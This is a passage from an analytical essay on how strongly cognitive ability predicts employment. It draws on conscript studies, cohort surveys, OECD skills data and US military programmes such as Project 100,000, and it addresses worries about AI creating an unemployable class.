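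Suppose that a firm has 100 units of computer systems and procedures, that 5 per cent of them become obsolete each year, and that one specialist can build one unit a year. The firm needs 5 specialists to replace the obsolete units. Better technology then makes it worth having 200 units. If the firm adds 10 a year, it needs 15 specialists at first and 20 by the tenth year. After that it needs only 10 for maintenance, so half of its specialists have to find other work, even though demand for them is still twice what it was before the technology arrived.

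In the model, these specialists move into routine work such as clerical jobs. Computers are replacing routine work, and people with less education must now compete with graduates for what remains. Pay for routine work cannot fall below what people could produce at home, so the least educated leave the labour force instead. Beaudry and colleagues suggest that graduates could win these jobs without being better at the work, just by being more likely to turn up on time.

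American survey data fit much of this story. The share of people aged 25 to 54 in managerial, professional and technical jobs rose until about 2000 and then levelled off, although the number of graduates kept growing. Graduates, who had been moving out of clerical and manual work in the 1990s, moved back into it after 2000. Meanwhile, people with only a high school education moved from office and factory jobs into lower-paid services. Their employment rate fell from 78 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2013, even though their real pay was about the same in both years.

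The share of young graduates who worked in business services, which include management consulting and data processing, rose from 17 per cent in 1990 to about 30 per cent in 2000, then fell to about 24 per cent by the end of the 2000s. Other companies hire these firms to install new technology. If business services had kept growing as they did in the 1990s and had employed the same mix of people, the share of young graduates in professional and managerial work would not have fallen.

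The surveys sample different people each year, so they do not show individual graduates taking jobs from individual high school leavers. Other changes could also have lowered employment. Imports from China grew rapidly after 2001 and destroyed factory jobs, and Beaudry and colleagues accept that this is probably part of the explanation. The high school group also changed as more people went to college. If those who went would have found work most easily, the group's employment rate would have fallen even without a cascade.

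### Tests of the cascade

Beaudry and colleagues also compared 231 American cities. For each additional percentage point by which managerial, professional and technical employment grew as a share of a city's population in the 1990s, the city's overall employment rate fell by about half a point more in the 2000s. This fits a boom followed by a bust, but it is weaker evidence that graduates pushed other people out, since any city that had an unusually good decade might have had a worse one next.

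The Swedish study offers a more direct check. If people leaving a declining occupation crowd into similar ones, they may hold down pay there, and a comparison with those occupations would then understate the harm. To test for this, Edin and colleagues left out groups of similar occupations in which some were declining and others were not. The estimated losses rose slightly, from 2–5 per cent to 3–6 per cent. Crowding would explain the increase, but so would the fact that the remaining workers in declining occupations had no similar, non-declining occupation to move into.

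Feigenbaum and Gross looked at whether young women who could no longer become operators pushed other groups out of jobs such as typing and waitressing. They concluded that employers had instead found new work for these women. Most of the growth in secretarial work after a city's switch was in industries that had not employed secretaries before (last column of the table). The loss of operator jobs was more likely to reduce young women's employment in cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand or where manufacturing dominated.

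Beaudry and colleagues' data on the great reversal end in 2013, so they could not be sure whether it was a permanent change or the result of two bad recessions. Official figures show that the employment rate of Americans aged 25 to 54 fell from about 81 per cent in 2000 to 75 per cent in 2010, but was back at 80 per cent by 2019. Many of the people who had been pushed out of work must therefore have been employable all along, and needed only a long enough boom. The recovery was less complete for men, whose employment rate in 2019 was still 2 to 3 percentage points lower than in 2000.

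## How strongly does cognitive ability predict whether a person has a job?

If work already demanded more reasoning than many people can manage, those who score low on cognitive tests would be much less likely than others to have a job. Scandinavian researchers are well placed to check this because their countries tested most young men for military service and recorded their benefits and earnings for decades. Low scorers work less than other people, but in most of these studies the majority of them have jobs. The size of the gap depends on whom researchers count as a low scorer and how many jobs were available at the time.

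### Conscripts in Norway and Denmark

In *IQ and mental health are vital predictors of work drop out*, Lie, Tveito and colleagues studied 918,888 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1980. Nearly all had gone before a draft board between the ages of 18 and 20, where they took a written test of reasoning and arithmetic and a military doctor rated their mental health. The researchers linked these results to benefit records from 1992 to 2008. The records cover at most 16 years of any man's life, so the researchers combined records from men of different ages to construct a typical career.

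| Men at the draft board | Years in employment between ages 20 and 45 | On disability benefit at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| IQ of 85 or more | 23.2 | under 3.1% |
| IQ below 85 | 20.6 | 7.8% |
| Mental health problems, any IQ | 19.6 | 12.6% |
| IQ below 85 and mental health problems | 18.1 | 18.9% |

Low scorers could therefore expect to be employed for 2.6 fewer years, a difference of 11 per cent. A doctor's brief assessment of a young man's mental health predicted a slightly larger difference.

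The risk of leaving work for good differed much more. Among men without mental health problems, those with a low IQ were about four times as likely as those with an average IQ to receive disability benefit before 35. Men with both a low IQ and mental health problems were 14 times as likely. These ratios are large partly because few young men with average scores receive the benefit. More than nine in ten low scorers were not receiving it at 35.

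This study counts a man as employed if he was drawing none of the benefits in the records, so its employment figures include students and some unemployed men. Including the unemployed probably overstates employment among low scorers, and including students does the same for high scorers, who stay in education longer. These errors partly cancel out when the two groups are compared, but 20.6 years is still too high an estimate of the time low scorers spent in paid work.

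The low-scoring group is also smaller than expected. It contains about 7 per cent of the men with a known score, whereas 16 per cent of a population should score below 85. This is partly because the draft board did not assess men with intellectual disabilities or severe mental disorders, who would have had the most trouble finding work.

*Low IQ as a predictor of unsuccessful educational and occupational achievement* (Hegelund, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues, 2018) linked the draft-board scores of 1,098,742 men in Denmark to official records of what they were doing at age 30. Men with low scores were more likely to be unemployed, to be not in work, education or training, and to receive sickness benefit, welfare or a disability pension. IQ predicted most of these outcomes much less strongly than it predicted failing to finish school or gain a qualification. The exception was disability pensions,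 as in Norway. The link with IQ did not consistently strengthen or weaken across five decades of birth years.

Incomes rose only modestly with IQ. At age 30, the median gross income was about $48,000 for men with an IQ of 70, $53,000 for those with an IQ of 100 and $58,000 for those with an IQ of 130. These small differences may partly reflect Denmark's unusually equal pay and the fact that many high scorers had only just finished their education at 30. The median income for men with an IQ of 70 was well above what Danish unemployment benefit or a disability pension pays, so most of those who came before the draft board probably had jobs.

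### Borderline scores in Britain and Finland

Conscription records leave out nearly all women. *The association between employment status and health among British adults* (Emerson, Hatton and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey that has followed men and women born in the United Kingdom during one week of 1970. The children never took a full IQ test, so the researchers estimated their IQs from shorter tests taken at age 10, or at age 5 if the later results were missing. They classified 2,108 children as having borderline intellectual functioning, an IQ of roughly 70 to 85, and 12,919 as scoring above that range.

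At age 42, 65 per cent of the borderline group had a job, compared with 78 per cent of those with higher scores. The gap had been half as large eight years earlier. The table shows the survey results alongside the national unemployment rate at the time.

| Year | Age | UK unemployment | Borderline group without a job | Higher scorers without a job | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 26 | about 8% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 15.1 |
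| 2000 | 30 | about 5% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 10.4 |
| 2004 | 34 | about 5% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 6.5 |
| 2008 | 38 | about 6% | 28.9% | 20.4% | 8.5 |
| 2012 | 42 | about 8% | 34.9% | 21.9% | 13.0 |

The gap was widest in the two years when unemployment was highest, as one would expect if employers hire low scorers when staff are scarce and turn them away when applicants are plentiful. This can't be proved from the five surveys, because they followed the same people as they aged, and employment also changes with age as young mothers stay at home and health later worsens. Over half of the borderline group did not take part at age 42, compared with 37 per cent of the higher scorers, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

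Even among the 426 people whose estimated IQ was 70 or below, 55 per cent had a job at age 42. Emerson and Hatton had earlier surveyed 1,273 English adults with mild or moderate intellectual disability and found only 26 per cent in work. The figures probably differ because people usually come to the notice of disability services when they have trouble managing everyday life, not because of a low test score alone.

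The same kind of selection explains much of a far worse result from Finland. In 1962, researchers asked 57 municipalities there to refer everyone they suspected of having an intellectual disability. Psychologists tested the children who were referred and found that many had borderline scores instead. *Borderline Intellectual Functioning and Vulnerability in Education, Employment and Family* (Peltopuro, Vesala and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 1998, when the borderline group were in their forties and early fifties, 44 per cent of them had a job, compared with 88 per cent of Finns of about the same age. Of the borderline group, 23 per cent were unemployed and 31 per cent received a pension.

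But the municipalities had about 417,000 inhabitants, of whom more than 50,000 must have had scores between 70 and 85. The psychologists identified only 760 of them, including children and adults, as borderline. Whatever made teachers suspect a disability in these 760 people could also have made it hard for them to keep a job.

Some of the children whom teachers and officials referred had average intelligence, and only 55 per cent of them had a job in 1998. Their employment gap with other Finns was about three quarters as large as the borderline group's. The samples were small, with 156 people in the borderline group and 91 in the group with average intelligence, and disability pensioners were more likely than others to return the questionnaire. Still, the borderline group's 44 per cent employment rate is a very misleading guide to employment among everyone with an IQ between 70 and 85.

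About three quarters of the borderline group's occupations were in industry and services, and the most common was cleaning. A few people had done much better than expected from their childhood scores, including a nurse, an engineer and a lecturer.

### The same skills in different labour markets

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. The survey's employment figures exclude anyone who was under 25 or still in education. Its tests included numeracy, the ability to use numbers in everyday problems. People learn numeracy and can forget it, so it is not the same as cognitive ability, but people who do well on a test of one tend to do well on a test of the other.

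According to the OECD's *Outcomes of investment in skills*, 70 per cent of adults with low numeracy are in the labour force, compared with 94 per cent of those with high numeracy. Within the labour force, 7 per cent of adults with low numeracy and 2 per cent of those with high numeracy are unemployed. These figures imply that about 65 per cent of all adults with low numeracy have a job, compared with 92 per cent of those with high numeracy. Most of the difference comes from people who are not looking for work.

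These groups also differ in other ways. For example, adults with low numeracy tend to be older and to have spent less time at school. Among people with the same education, age, sex and family situation, those whose numeracy is one standard deviation higher are 4 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force. At that rate, a difference of three standard deviations would correspond to only 12 points, half of the raw gap. Among people in the labour force, those whose numeracy is one standard deviation higher are only 0.9 points more likely to have a job.

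Unlike IQ, the OECD's scale is the same everywhere, so it can be used to compare people with similar skills in different economies. In Singapore, 79 per cent of adults with low numeracy are in the labour force. The gap in participation between the least and most numerate is under 15 percentage points in Singapore, Japan and South Korea, and at least 32 points in Austria, Finland, Germany and Italy. In Spain and Italy, the unemployment rate is at least 10 points higher among the least numerate than among the most numerate, while in Denmark, Israel and Poland the difference is less than 1 point. A fixed minimum level of numeracy for employment could not produce such different results, so wage floors, benefits, retirement ages and the mix of industries must also matter a great deal.

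The link between skills and employment was also weaker in 2023 than in the previous survey, which most countries carried out in 2011 and 2012. The OECD suggests that this was because labour markets had tightened, leaving employers with fewer applicants for each vacancy. Numeracy's link with having a job generally weakened more in countries where unemployment had fallen further. Many of the estimates for single countries are too imprecise to rely on, but the pattern matches the British one. It also fits the recovery in American employment before 2019, when many people who had seemed shut out of work found jobs again.

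Many people with weak skills are employable when labour is scarce, which is a reason to worry less about a large unemployable class. But if AI made labour plentiful for decades, the employment gap between low and high scorers could become much wider than it is now, even if no job became harder to do.

### Reasoning or reliability?

People with low scores might lose jobs because they reason less well, or because they also tend to lack other qualities that employers want. The best evidence on this comes from Sweden, where every conscript took a cognitive test and had an interview with a psychologist. The psychologist judged whether each man could cope with armed combat, and gave high marks for persistence, social skills and emotional stability, traits that economists call non-cognitive ability.

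*The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2009) compared the cognitive and non-cognitive scores of 14,703 men with their work situation in 2006, when they were between 32 and 41. Among men with similar education and experience, those who scored one standard deviation lower in non-cognitive ability were 3.3 percentage points more likely to have received unemployment support that year. Those who scored one standard deviation lower in cognitive ability were 1.1 points more likely to have received it. Unemployed men also found work about a month sooner for each additional standard deviation of non-cognitive ability, but cognitive ability made no measurable difference to how long they searched.

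The contrast was even greater for very low earnings. A fall of one standard deviation in non-cognitive ability raised a man's chance of being in the lowest-earning tenth by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for the same fall in cognitive ability.

Part of this difference comes from comparing men with the same schooling. Cognitive ability helps people get through school, and this comparison leaves out that benefit. But non-cognitive ability was still the much stronger predictor of unemployment when Lindqvist and Vestman did not adjust for higher education and experience.

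Lindqvist and Vestman explain the result by looking at what employers pay for. A more persistent and sociable man earns more in almost any occupation. Extra cognitive ability raises pay a lot in skilled jobs but hardly at all among men near the bottom of the scale, who mostly do unskilled work. Sweden has no legal minimum wage, but unions negotiate wage floors high enough to keep some workers out of jobs. A man near that floor can lose his job if his productivity falls slightly, and at that level productivity depends mostly on non-cognitive ability. In the 2011 journal version of their paper, they add that cognitive ability is the better predictor of earnings above the median.

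In the Swedish data, however, low earnings were noticeably more common among men with the lowest of the nine possible cognitive scores than among men one score higher, so weak reasoning ability alone may keep a few people out of work. The interview score may also partly reflect health, since the psychologist tended to give lower marks to conscripts with health problems.

The two kinds of ability have a correlation of about 0.4, so studies that measure only IQ can overstate its effect. When Lindqvist and Vestman left the psychologists' scores out of their calculation, the apparent effect of cognitive ability on unemployment roughly doubled. The Norwegian and Danish figures are probably too high for the same reason.

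The underclass Amodei describes consists of people whom AI surpasses in intellectual ability. In Sweden in 2006, the men who had the most trouble finding or keeping work mostly lacked something other than intellectual ability. An AI that reasons better than a warehouse worker would not necessarily replace him if the firm values him for turning up every day, although a reliable robot might.

### Certificates and hiring tests

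Employers rarely know an applicant's IQ, so a low score must affect employment in other ways, the most important of which is schooling. In the Swedish data, a man with one standard deviation more cognitive ability was 16 percentage points more likely to have a university degree, while the same difference in non-cognitive ability added less than 5 points.

Qualifications also serve as signals, since an employer may assume that someone without a school certificate would be hard to train. The OECD describes research in which formal education matters most early in a career and skills matter more later, presumably because employers have by then seen what people can do. A low scorer can benefit from this only after getting past the application form and into a first job.

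Some employers test applicants' reasoning. For decades, psychologists believed that scores on such tests had a correlation of about 0.51 with later job performance, which made the tests one of the best ways to choose staff. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who were hired, and their scores vary less than those of all applicants, which makes a test look less predictive than it is. Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had adjusted far too much for this. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had a higher correlation of 0.42.

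The revision raises the estimated chance that a low scorer would do a job well. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, an applicant who scores one standard deviation below the average has a 28 per cent chance of outperforming the average applicant when the correlation is 0.51, and a 37 per cent chance when it is 0.31. An employer who rejects everyone with such a score therefore turns away many people who would have performed above average.

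American law also restricts these tests. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept its Black employees in its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act outlawed this in 1965, the company began to require a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. White employees who had neither were already doing those jobs satisfactorily. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that if a requirement excludes Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, the employer must show that it is related to the job in order to use it, even if the employer does not intend to discriminate.

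The ruling still allows ability tests, but a firm that uses a general reasoning test may have to prove its value in court. The ruling also applies to diplomas, but employers routinely ask for them and applicants seldom challenge the requirement. School credentials therefore probably explain more of the American employment gap than tests do.

### Slow learners and the cost of training

People who reason quickly usually learn a new job faster, as armed forces have found when training recruits with a wide range of cognitive test scores. A slow learner may eventually do the work just as well but still cost the employer too much to train.

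Suppose that each week of training a packer costs a firm $600, including the supervisor's time. After that, the packer brings in $200 a week more than he costs. The average packer leaves after 50 weeks, including training. Someone who learns the job in 4 weeks costs the firm $2,400 to train and then earns it $9,200. Someone who needs 15 weeks costs $9,000 to train and earns it only $7,000, so the firm loses $2,000 by hiring him. If he stayed for 100 weeks, he would earn it $17,000, and the firm would gain $8,000 overall.

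Stable jobs therefore suit slow learners. If new software changed the packer's work every year, the firm would have to pay for much of the training again, and the person who needs 15 weeks might never produce enough to cover that expense. A public training subsidy would help him more than it would help a quick learner.

### Health

Low scores predicted disability benefits especially strongly in Norway and Denmark, which means that much of the link between ability and employment must involve health. *Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age* reports on 44,144 Swedish men, of whom 4,899 began to receive a disability pension between 1991 and 2008. The men who had scored below the middle of the nine-point scale at conscription were about 33 per cent of the group but 52 per cent of the new pensioners. Roughly 17 in every 100 of these lower-scoring men began to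 receive a pension, compared with 8 in every 100 of the others.

One reason is that people with lower scores are more likely to smoke, drink heavily and not follow medical treatment, according to research reviewed in *Intelligence and Disability Pension in Swedish Men and Women*. The paper also lists physically strenuous work as a risk factor for a disability pension. Labourers have lower scores on average, and a labourer with a damaged back may have to stop working, whereas an accountant with the same injury can often continue.

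Mental illness matters too. PsyPost's *Adolescent cognitive scores and schooling linked to adult mental health outcomes* describes a study in which almost 30 per cent of the lowest-scoring conscripts later received a mental health diagnosis, about three times the share among the highest-scoring. The share was nearly 40 per cent among low scorers who left school as soon as the law allowed. Men with a university degree were less likely to be diagnosed, whatever their score.

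Bad health can also result from not working. In the British survey, people without jobs reported worse physical and mental health at every age, whether or not they had low childhood scores. Emerson and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to illness keeping people out of work and how much to being out of work making them ill.

### Does low ability cause joblessness?

Unemployment could lower test scores if people lose skills they don't use. This may explain part of the OECD's results, because the survey measures numeracy and employment at the same time. It cannot explain the results of the conscription studies, because nearly all the men in them took the test before their careers had properly begun.

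Schooling is harder to rule out, because it raises IQ scores. A boy who leaves school early because of illness or trouble at home may score lower at 18 than he would have otherwise, and may struggle to find work for the same reasons. Lindqvist and Vestman point out that the Swedish conscripts' schooling could differ by up to three years when they took the test. Effort may also play a part, since a recruit who did not try hard on the test may not try hard at work.

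Family background could affect both people's cognitive test scores and whether they have a job. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compared the scores of 368,165 young men with records of their childhoods up to age 15. Men who had experienced adversity, such as poverty or serious illness in the family, tended to have lower scores.

One way to allow for family background is to compare brothers, who share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood. Hegelund, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of familial factors*, studied 364,193 Danish men who had at least one full brother in the draft-board records. If family background fully explained the link between IQ and later success, the brother with the lower score would do no worse than the other. The researchers attributed an appreciable part of the link to what brothers share. But once they had also allowed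 for other differences between the men, only the link with school grades clearly changed when they compared brothers instead of unrelated men. The links with income at age 30 and with how soon men began to receive social benefits stayed much the same.

This is fairly good evidence that something besides family background connects low scores with trouble at work, but it does not prove that reasoning ability is responsible. Brothers can also differ in persistence, health and how a difficult birth affected them, and any of these might influence both the test score and the career.

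Having educated parents does not seem to protect people with low IQ scores from being out of work. *The Modifying Influence of Family Social Background*, a study of 277,938 Danish men, found that the link between IQ and not being in work, education or training at age 30 was about the same whatever the parents' level of education.

Some people with low scores still have successful careers. In *Career outcomes of adolescents with below average IQ*, adolescents in the lowest-scoring fifth had better careers in midlife if they had hoped to go further in education. Nothing else the researchers measured, including parents' social position, predicted success in this group. Encouraging all low scorers to aim higher might not have the same effect, because the more ambitious adolescents may already have been coping well at school or had talents that the test didn't measure.

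## Is there a minimum level of cognitive ability for having a job?

The psychologist Jordan Peterson has popularised the idea that the US armed forces have found a minimum level of cognitive ability for having a job. In *IQ Does Not Define Human Beings*, a conversation with the intelligence researcher Richard Haier, Peterson said that American law forbids the military to take anyone with an IQ below 83. He said the armed forces had concluded by the 1980s that no training could make such people more useful than not. That would exclude about 10 per cent of the population from working for an employer that always needs people and is used to training them. Haier added that the 16 per cent of Americans with an IQ of 85 or less would not find a stable job that pays a livable wage.

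Peterson is roughly right about where the military cut-off is. But the armed forces have employed hundreds of thousands of people who scored close to it, and most of the ones researchers studied did their jobs adequately.

### The rule on recruits

The U.S. Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024) sets its limits in percentiles of the AFQT, which combines verbal and mathematics tests, rather than in IQ scores. In any year, no more than 4 per cent of a service's new recruits may score between the 10th and 30th percentiles, equivalent to IQs of about 81 to 92. The Secretary of Defense can raise the limit to 20 per cent if a service asks. Applicants without a high school diploma normally have to reach the 31st percentile. The armed forces reject everyone below the 10th percentile, a policy that goes back to their difficulties in training such men during the Second World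 War.

These limits have changed much faster than people's abilities. During the Second World War the minimum was at times as low as the 6th percentile, an IQ of about 77, and during the Korean War it was the 10th. The cap on low scorers was 25 per cent of recruits in the early 1980s, then 20 per cent for four decades, and has been 4 per cent since December 2023. In 2023 Congress also required any service to run a preparatory course if low scorers make up more than a tenth of its recruits. Recruits on the course must raise their score by 10 points or get past the 30th percentile before basic training, and the service discharges those who make no real progress within 90 days. The course would make little sense if nobody with a low score could learn anything useful.

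An employer with more applicants than places may also reject people who would do the job well enough. More than 400,000 people applied to the US armed forces in 2003, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Predicting Readiness for Military Service*, and the services needed far fewer. They have a fixed number of places and pay all new recruits on the same scale, so a low scorer cannot offer to work for less. Suppose that 85% of low scorers would get through training, compared with 94% of other applicants. A service with plenty of both will take only the second group, so its entrance rule reflects whom it prefers and excludes low scorers even though most of them would have become competent soldiers.

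### Project 100,000

The figures of 85 and 94 come from Project 100,000, the largest test of what low scorers can do. Between October 1966 and December 1971, the armed forces admitted 341,127 men under lower test standards (91 per cent) or lower physical standards (9 per cent). Their median IQ was 83, so about half scored at or below the level at which Peterson believes people become useless to the military. *Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026) reviews the research on these men. Warne called the project a "spectacular failure" in 2020 but now considers its results mixed.

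Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, presented the project as a way out of poverty. He believed that the entrance tests underestimated poor men and that good teaching would reveal their ability. Of the men who joined, 45 per cent had been unemployed and 37 per cent were Black. The typical recruit read at the level of a child of 11 or 12. A little over half had volunteered, some because they expected to be drafted anyway.

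Most of them succeeded, though less often than the men in a comparison group.

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Repeated part of basic training | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Passed training for their assigned job | 90% | 96% |
| Received a minor punishment within two years | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Faced a court martial within two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
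| Reached the fourth or fifth rank within two years | 67% | 82% |

These pass rates depended partly on which jobs the men trained for, and the services gave most of them simple work. About a third of those in the Army went into combat jobs, and others became cooks, supply clerks, mechanics or telephone linemen. Even in these jobs, they learned more slowly than other recruits. Army researchers reported in 1969 that recruits from the bottom fifth of the ability range needed two to six times as much instruction and prompting as more able recruits to reach minimum proficiency in tasks such as assembling a rifle.

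The Navy put 30 of the men, whose IQs were between 85 and 90, through three harder courses in repairing airframes, the bodies of aircraft. Instructors expected the men to struggle with the theory in the early courses and do better once they reached the practical work, so they gave them extra help and time. A third of the men had to repeat the most basic course, and more than 85 per cent had to repeat each of the other two. Six of the 30 (20 per cent) failed the last course, in a programme where about 1 per cent of trainees usually failed. The men knew much less about the job than ordinary trainees, but the difference in practical skills such as metalworking was smaller and could have been due to chance. After the men had been in the job for seven months, their supervisors rated them lower than their colleagues.

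Warne regards this as a clear example of the limits that a low IQ sets, and the results certainly fell well short of McNamara's hopes. But most of the men completed the training, although they needed more teaching than the Navy would normally provide when it had other men who needed far less.

The results were better in simple jobs. Army researchers compared men of different ability and experience in four occupations, using supervisors' ratings, a test of job knowledge and a scored trial of the work. Men with low ability scores did worse on the trial in all four jobs straight after training. Low-scoring cooks and tank crewmen took at least five years to catch up, and low-scoring repairmen and supply specialists never caught up. Low scorers also continued to know less about their jobs, which would matter most when something unusual happened. Still, supervisors rated most men at every level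 of ability as satisfactory.

Those ratings may be too high, because McNamara wanted the project to succeed and officers knew it. But he had ordered that nobody tell supervisors which men belonged to it. The order also makes the many stories about hopeless Project 100,000 soldiers in Vietnam less reliable, since an officer who remembered a bad soldier could not reliably know whether the man had entered through the project. Nobody has established whether the men died at a higher rate than other soldiers.

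### Civilian life afterwards

Most of the men had to leave after one tour of duty because the services had not lowered their standards for re-enlistment. Only 32 per cent of those in the Army were eligible to stay. A small group of 8,262 men were still serving in 1983, and nearly a fifth of them held senior ranks that involve supervising dozens or hundreds of people.

Warne summarises two follow-up studies that compared the men who left with similar men who had never served, and reached opposite conclusions about whether the project helped. In the first, from 1974, veterans aged 24 earned 7.5 per cent more than non-veterans if they had finished high school and 12.8 per cent more if they had not. In the second, from 1986 and 1987, full-time workers who had been in Project 100,000 earned 28 per cent less per hour than non-veterans, and 16 per cent of the veterans were unemployed, compared with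 3 per cent of the non-veterans.

Part of the reason may be that the non-veterans had spent longer building civilian careers. By midlife, 68 per cent of them had received some training outside college, compared with 42 per cent of the veterans. Most employers place little value on experience of cooking for an army or firing a tank gun. But men were not randomly assigned to the project, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

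The people in these studies who never served are the most useful for judging whether there is a minimum. The 1974 study looked at men from the 10th to 15th percentiles, with IQs of about 81 to 84. At age 24, 82 per cent of both veterans and non-veterans had full-time jobs, and another 8 per cent had part-time jobs. So nine out of ten young men at Peterson's cut-off were working, though the economy then had far more factory jobs than today's.

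### The scoring error of 1976 to 1980

The armed forces soon repeated the experiment by accident. In January 1976 they adopted a single set of tests, the ASVAB, to choose recruits and assign them to jobs (Boyer 1981, *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted*). Marine Corps drill instructors soon complained that the new recruits were "just slow, really slow", although their scores looked normal. CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* describes how an analyst named Sims found the reason. The table that converted answers into percentiles was wrong at the lower end and gave weak applicants 15 to 17 points too many. A man who belonged at the 14th percentile would have scored at about the 30th.

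Before the services corrected the mistake in 1980, it had let in 423,590 low scorers, more than Project 100,000 had in a longer period. Warne writes that performance noticeably deteriorated this time, whereas the earlier project had been too small to change how the forces worked. (In its first full year, the average IQ of new Army recruits fell by only one point, from 101.3 to 100.3.)

A sergeant can give extra attention to one slow recruit in a platoon, but not to ten. Employing low scorers may therefore become harder as their number grows. That would justify limiting their share of recruits, as Congress did in September 1980, and it would also be a reason for caution about any plan to place very large numbers of slow learners with the same employers.

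### Gottfredson's case for a narrow range of jobs

Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist who studies intelligence at work, interprets Project 100,000 much more pessimistically in *g, Jobs, and Life* (2001). She points out that the pass rates in basic training, 94.6 per cent for the project's men and 97.5 per cent for the others, look similar only because few people in either group failed. The odds of failing were 5.4 to 94.6 for the project's men, about 2.2 times the odds of 2.5 to 97.5 for the others.

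A military career also consists of many hurdles in a row. A man with an 89 per cent chance of clearing each of six hurdles has a 50 per cent chance of clearing them all. If his chance at each is 95 per cent, that rises to 74 per cent. Gottfredson calculates that fewer than half of the project's men were still in the forces after 18 months, against 73 per cent of the comparison group. She thinks intelligence affects civilian careers in the same way, by giving people a small advantage in almost everything they do.

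The calculation is a useful corrective to looking only at the pass rates, but its result probably reflects the end of the Vietnam War as much as the men themselves. Up to June 1969, the services discharged only 4 to 11 per cent of them early. After that the forces shrank quickly, and Warne notes that officers who had to reduce numbers often discharged low scorers first. Civilians also get more chances, because a man who loses one warehouse job can apply for another, while a man discharged from the Army usually cannot rejoin soon afterwards.

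Gottfredson's broader argument is about which jobs are open to low scorers. Researchers comparing hundreds of occupations find that their demands differ most in how much information workers have to process. Workers in more complex jobs plan and decide for themselves, while those in simpler jobs follow a fixed routine under a supervisor. In data from a company that sells ability tests, the median IQ of applicants rises from about 87 for factory packers to 120 for lawyers. Gottfredson has written elsewhere that no civilian occupation routinely recruits people with an IQ below 80. One military report that Warne quotes similarly recommended practical jobs for low scorers that need little reading and allow "extensive supervision".

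But Gottfredson's own figures suggest that a firm minimum is unlikely. If the median applicant for packing work has an IQ of 87, half of the applicants score lower, and around a quarter probably score below 80. She also finds that ability makes the least difference in the simplest jobs, where reliability and physical strength can matter more, so low scorers are at the smallest disadvantage in the jobs they are most likely to apply for. A narrow range of occupations can still employ a great many people, as cleaning and warehouse work do.

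The narrow range does make them vulnerable. Someone who could do 200 occupations loses little if machines take over three of them, but someone who can do only five might lose most of their options at once.

The range of simple jobs can change. When the US draft was about to end in the 1970s, the Air Force expected to get fewer able recruits. Gottfredson describes a proposal to take the easier tasks out of various specialist jobs and combine them into new jobs that less able men could do. She thinks civilian employers constantly do the same on a small scale, by giving each worker a little more or less to do than is in the job description.

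### When a person is worth hiring

As with the warehouse worker in the first section, a firm can afford to employ someone when

value of output − cost of support + subsidy ≥ wage floor

with every term measured per hour of work. Support includes training, whose cost is spread over the hours the person stays. Cognitive ability does not appear in this condition. It matters only through its effects on output and support, and so do health, persistence, the design of the job and the price of what the firm sells.

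In his conversation with Haier, Peterson describes helping a client with an IQ that was probably below 80 to find work. A bicycle and book shop employed the man for as long as a public programme paid a subsidy, then let him go. A charity then had him fold letters for envelopes. Peterson spent about 30 hours teaching him to fold accurately, but the man also had to work fast, fold around stapled photographs and match French and English letters to the right envelopes, which he could not manage. Peterson tells the story to show how little such people can do. It also shows that the man could keep a job while it was subsidised, and that the second job might have suited him if somebody else had sorted the letters.

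Suppose a worker in a hospital laundry does $18 worth of washing and folding an hour. A supervisor who costs $30 an hour spends 10 minutes of every hour helping him, which costs the laundry $5. His training cost $3,000, and he will probably stay for 1,500 hours, so it adds another $2 an hour. The laundry can pay him at most $11 an hour without losing money, but the lowest wage it may pay is $12.

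| What changes | Output | Support | Subsidy | Most the laundry can pay | Above the $12 floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $18 | $7 | – | $11 | No |
| He needs help for 6 minutes an hour | $18 | $5 | – | $13 | Yes |
| He only folds, which he does faster | $20 | $7 | – | $13 | Yes |
| He stays for 3,000 hours | $18 | $6 | – | $12 | Just |
| The state pays part of his wage | $18 | $7 | $2 | $13 | Yes |
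| A labour shortage raises laundry prices by 10% | $19.80 | $7 | – | $12.80 | Yes |
| A machine lowers laundry prices by a third | $12 | $7 | – | $5 | No |

Most of these changes are small, and any of the first five would make him employable without changing his IQ. The last would exclude him and many faster workers, and he would fall too far short for a modest subsidy or a patient supervisor to make up the difference.

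Even if he meets the condition, he may not get the job, because the laundry may have only one free workstation and other applicants for it. A faster worker might produce $24 an hour and need $2 of support, so the laundry would make $10 an hour by employing her at the $12 floor. It would make only $1 by employing him, even after one of the $2 improvements. He gets the job if the laundry has room for both of them, or if a shortage of workers pushes her pay up to $21 or more. The armed forces accept low scorers in wartime and turn them away in peacetime for the same reason. This also fits the British survey in the previous section, where the employment gap was narrower when unemployment was low.

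### Jobs for people with intellectual disability

One way to test whether people with an IQ below 83 can do useful work is to try to place people with much lower scores in jobs. The US Social Security Administration did this in the 1980s with 745 recipients of disability benefits who had an intellectual disability and an average IQ of 57. In the year before the test, only about one in ten had held an ordinary job, and a third had been in sheltered workshops, which provide work specifically for disabled people.

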